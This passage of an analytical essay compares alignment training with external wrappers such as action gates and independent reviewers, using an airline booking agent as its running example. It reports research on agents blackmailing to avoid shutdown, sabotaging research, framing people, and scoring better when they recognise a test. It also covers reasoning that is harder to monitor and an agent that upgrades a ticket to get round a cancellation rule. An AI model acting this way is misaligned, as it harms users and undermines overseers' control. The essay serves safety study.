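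Sawaf proposes a separate layer that would check everything passing between the model and its users before it took effect, and apply rules set by public authorities. Someone other than the model's operator would oversee the layer, and outsiders could inspect its decisions. Sawaf argues for this design on conceptual grounds, without experiments, and leaves the technical details to a later paper.

Sawaf's standard is also very strict. A framework must handle everything from a single harmful reply to deliberate misuse and unauthorised action by autonomous agents, and it gets no credit for covering only part of this range. The airline's gate would fail because it covers only bookings and the airline runs both the gate and the agent. The gate would still prevent unauthorised changes, but the airline can't provide independent proof that it works, so passengers have to trust the airline.

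*Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, a post from 2023, proposes a cheaper kind of separation. In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, a fresh copy of the language model, which took no part in the planning, reviews each plan before the agent carries it out:

1. Scripted prompts ask how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be.
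2. Another fresh copy answers several versions of a question about how likely each bad outcome is, and a program averages the answers.
3. If an outcome is too severe and too likely, the system revises the plan or asks a person.

Asking a reviewer about an action's worst side effect could catch problems that a gate would miss. For example, the reviewer might notice that cancelling a ticket before checking that the replacement flight has seats could leave the customer stranded.

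According to the post, the review should add little overhead, because developers will want to check whether plans are effective anyway. The verifier tax experiments by Sah and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Their verifier, also a copy of the agent's model, at least doubled the number of tokens, though they tested only two small models.

A copy also tends to have the same blind spots. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent breaks a rule in a given situation, and $m$ the chance that the reviewer would miss the breach. Averaged over all situations, the rate of breaches that get through is

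$$\mathbb{E}[pm] = \mathbb{E}[p]\,\mathbb{E}[m] + \text{Cov}(p, m).$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the situations that mislead the agent also tend to mislead the reviewer. Suppose 1% of requests are confusing. The agent breaks a rule in 10% of these and never in the others, so it breaks a rule in one request out of 1,000. The reviewer would miss half of the breaches in confusing requests and about 4.5% in the others, or about 5% averaged over all requests. If the agent's and reviewer's errors were independent, one breach would get through per 20,000 requests. The actual rate is one per 2,000, because all the breaches occur in confusing requests, where the reviewer misses half of them.

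The post suggests using models from different families, which should reduce the overlap. A gate written in ordinary code reduces it further, because wording that confuses a language model has no effect on a program that only checks whether the customer pressed a button.

### How capable the wrapper must be

However, code can't check everything. Deciding whether "whatever it costs" gives permission for a $900 change requires interpreting what the customer meant. The harder such judgements are, the closer a wrapper must come to the capability of the model it constrains, and the airline then has to trust the judgement of a second powerful model.

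One proposal tries to avoid this with two models of different sizes. A small model, trained to behave well, would handle all contact with the world. It would query a large model trained only to predict text, which would have no authority to act. The hope is that a small model would be easier to train for good behaviour, and that it could query the large one about what people value instead of relying on its own knowledge. But the proposal doesn't include a method for training the small model.

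The obvious objection is that a small model couldn't judge actions with complex or subtle effects, while a larger one would bring back the original problem. As the constrained model becomes more capable, it may also find ways around the wrapper that the wrapper's designers did not foresee. A wrapper like this might still work for models slightly more capable than today's, giving researchers more time to find something better.

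These objections are much weaker when the constraint only has to check a simple fact. The airline's gate doesn't need to be as intelligent as the agent to check whether the customer confirmed a change.

### Who can remove the wrapper

Whoever runs the software can usually switch the wrapper off. An airline manager facing a long queue of delayed passengers might disable the confirmation check for an afternoon and forget to turn it back on. Sawaf similarly complains that guardrails from AI companies are "removable by the vendor".

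Whether training is harder to remove than external constraints depends on who has the weights. If the airline rents its model, it can't undo the supplier's training or remove the supplier's filters. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can leave out any wrapper and train the model further, so neither approach constrains an owner who doesn't want constraints.

Sawaf's separate layer would take this choice away from the operator, but someone would have to make operators install it. Sawaf criticises existing laws because they depend on AI companies' cooperation, and a law requiring the layer would partly depend on it too. The developers addressed in *userland alignment* can't compel anyone. The post expresses the hope that most people will use a dangerous future model inside a harness that steers it towards safety. This could reduce the harm from ordinary use but wouldn't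 affect anyone who deliberately chose a different harness.

### What training carries over to new situations

The strongest argument for training is that it can affect behaviour in situations nobody wrote a rule for. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the agent can avoid shutdown by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

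The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be honest and leave important decisions to people, and removed the instructions before training. The new answers explained more of the ethical reasoning behind the AI's choice, and training on them worked much better.

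Finally, they trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security expert at a power company asks whether to let automated defences act more freely without human approval. The AI discusses the risks and leaves the decision to the people responsible. These conversations are quite unlike the test, because the AI only gives advice.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test |
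|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with better reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations achieved about the same result as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The improvement also carried over better to a separate automated audit of a wider range of behaviour, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour on held-out audits. This is risky because a developer could mistake the better test results for a safer model.

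The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Before training on the advice conversations, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution more closely. This constitution describes how Claude should think and behave, and is separate from the list used for Anthropic's classifiers. Without this rewriting, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time. The results are good evidence for training on carefully reasoned answers, but they don't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of better answers in general. The researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

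They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar approach, and found that teaching a model the content of its specification before alignment training improves how that training generalises.

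Chen and colleagues also found that their best training methods reduced the targeted faults on a held-out benchmark, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the most obvious kind of training carried over badly. But Lindsey wrote seven months later, with experience of newer models, while most of the earlier experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Lindsey's post is an overview of a research team's plans, so it offers an informed judgement but no rate to compare with the 22% and 3%.

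Frontier models acting as agents also misbehave in tests, despite their training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, giving false labels and coaching whistleblowers.

A good test score may also mean only that a model recognises the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, misbehaved in 0% of cases. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this rose to roughly 8% when researchers reduced the model's awareness that it was being tested. A gate doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks an unconfirmed booking change whether or not the agent believes the customer is real.

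Wrappers can also be too narrow, as Li, Ma and colleagues found when they ran their search without a critic. But a programmer can sometimes find the problem by reading the code, while a developer who suspects the same fault in a model's weights has to run more tests.

### Testing the same rule both ways

A fair comparison would apply one written rule to one model in four versions: with neither method, with training alone, with a wrapper alone, and with both. If $y_{00}$, $y_{10}$, $y_{01}$ and $y_{11}$ are the safe success rates of these versions, in that order, then

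$$y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$$

measures how much more the two methods achieve together than their separate effects would add up to.

Yaron and colleagues used this design to test their Exoskeleton Reasoning prompt, measuring accuracy instead of safe success. In their results, this quantity is the 14.2 points they gained from combining the prompt with fine-tuning. But they tested only one small model this way, and their wrapper was a prompt, which the model could ignore. The result may be quite different for an action gate.

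Kutasov and colleagues had most of what they needed for a similar test, but they compared only different kinds of training. They used instructions to generate good answers and then trained the model on those answers without the instructions. Testing the original model with the instructions still in its prompt would have shown how much of the fall from 22% to 3% a simple wrapper could have achieved.

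Figures from separate studies can't fill this gap. Agent-C's 100% conformance means an agent never made a tool call that broke certain formal rules. A misbehaviour rate of 3% describes choices in fictional dilemmas, many of which no formal rule would cover. We can't tell from these figures how well either method would work on the other's task.

An airline could run the comparison with its confirmation rule, testing the four versions on ordinary requests, unusual ones such as the message from the customer stuck in traffic, and attempts to trick the agent. Finally, it should repeal the rule and test all four again. The gate would stop enforcing the rule as soon as a programmer deleted it, but a trained model might keep requesting confirmations the airline no longer wanted.

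### Using training and wrappers together

The two methods suit different parts of the airline's policy. A gate is better for a rule that depends on a few recorded facts, such as whether the customer confirmed the change, because one mistake by the agent can't override it. Training is better for qualities like honesty and tact, which no short program can check. If a customer asks whether a delayed flight is likely to leave today, the airline wants a truthful answer even though it has no rule about that question.

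Training also affects what happens after the gate blocks something. In the cancellation case that He and colleagues describe, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class in order to cancel it. A gate can block that trick once someone has thought of it. An agent that understood the rule's purpose might instead tell the customer that the ticket didn't qualify.

Better training should also mean fewer blocked actions, and so fewer delays for customers. Suppose the airline's agent handles 10,000 booking changes a day. If it tries to skip the confirmation in 2% of them, the gate blocks 200 changes. If training reduces this to 0.1%, the gate blocks 10, and an employee could review each one. Better-trained models may therefore need lighter wrappers, but a rare unauthorised change can still be expensive enough to justify the gate.

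*Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* warns that this success could cause problems, because developers have less everyday reason to maintain their other safeguards when a model rarely proposes anything harmful. They will also want to weaken any review that is slow or rejects too many plans. An airline whose gate blocked only ten calls a day might decide that it no longer needed the gate, even though training had failed to prevent those ten calls.

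Wrappers that rely on reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is responding with monitors that inspect the model's internal activity. An airline that rents its model depends on its supplier for that kind of monitoring. The airline's own gate can still check each booking change, which requires only the proposed call and a record of what the customer agreed to.
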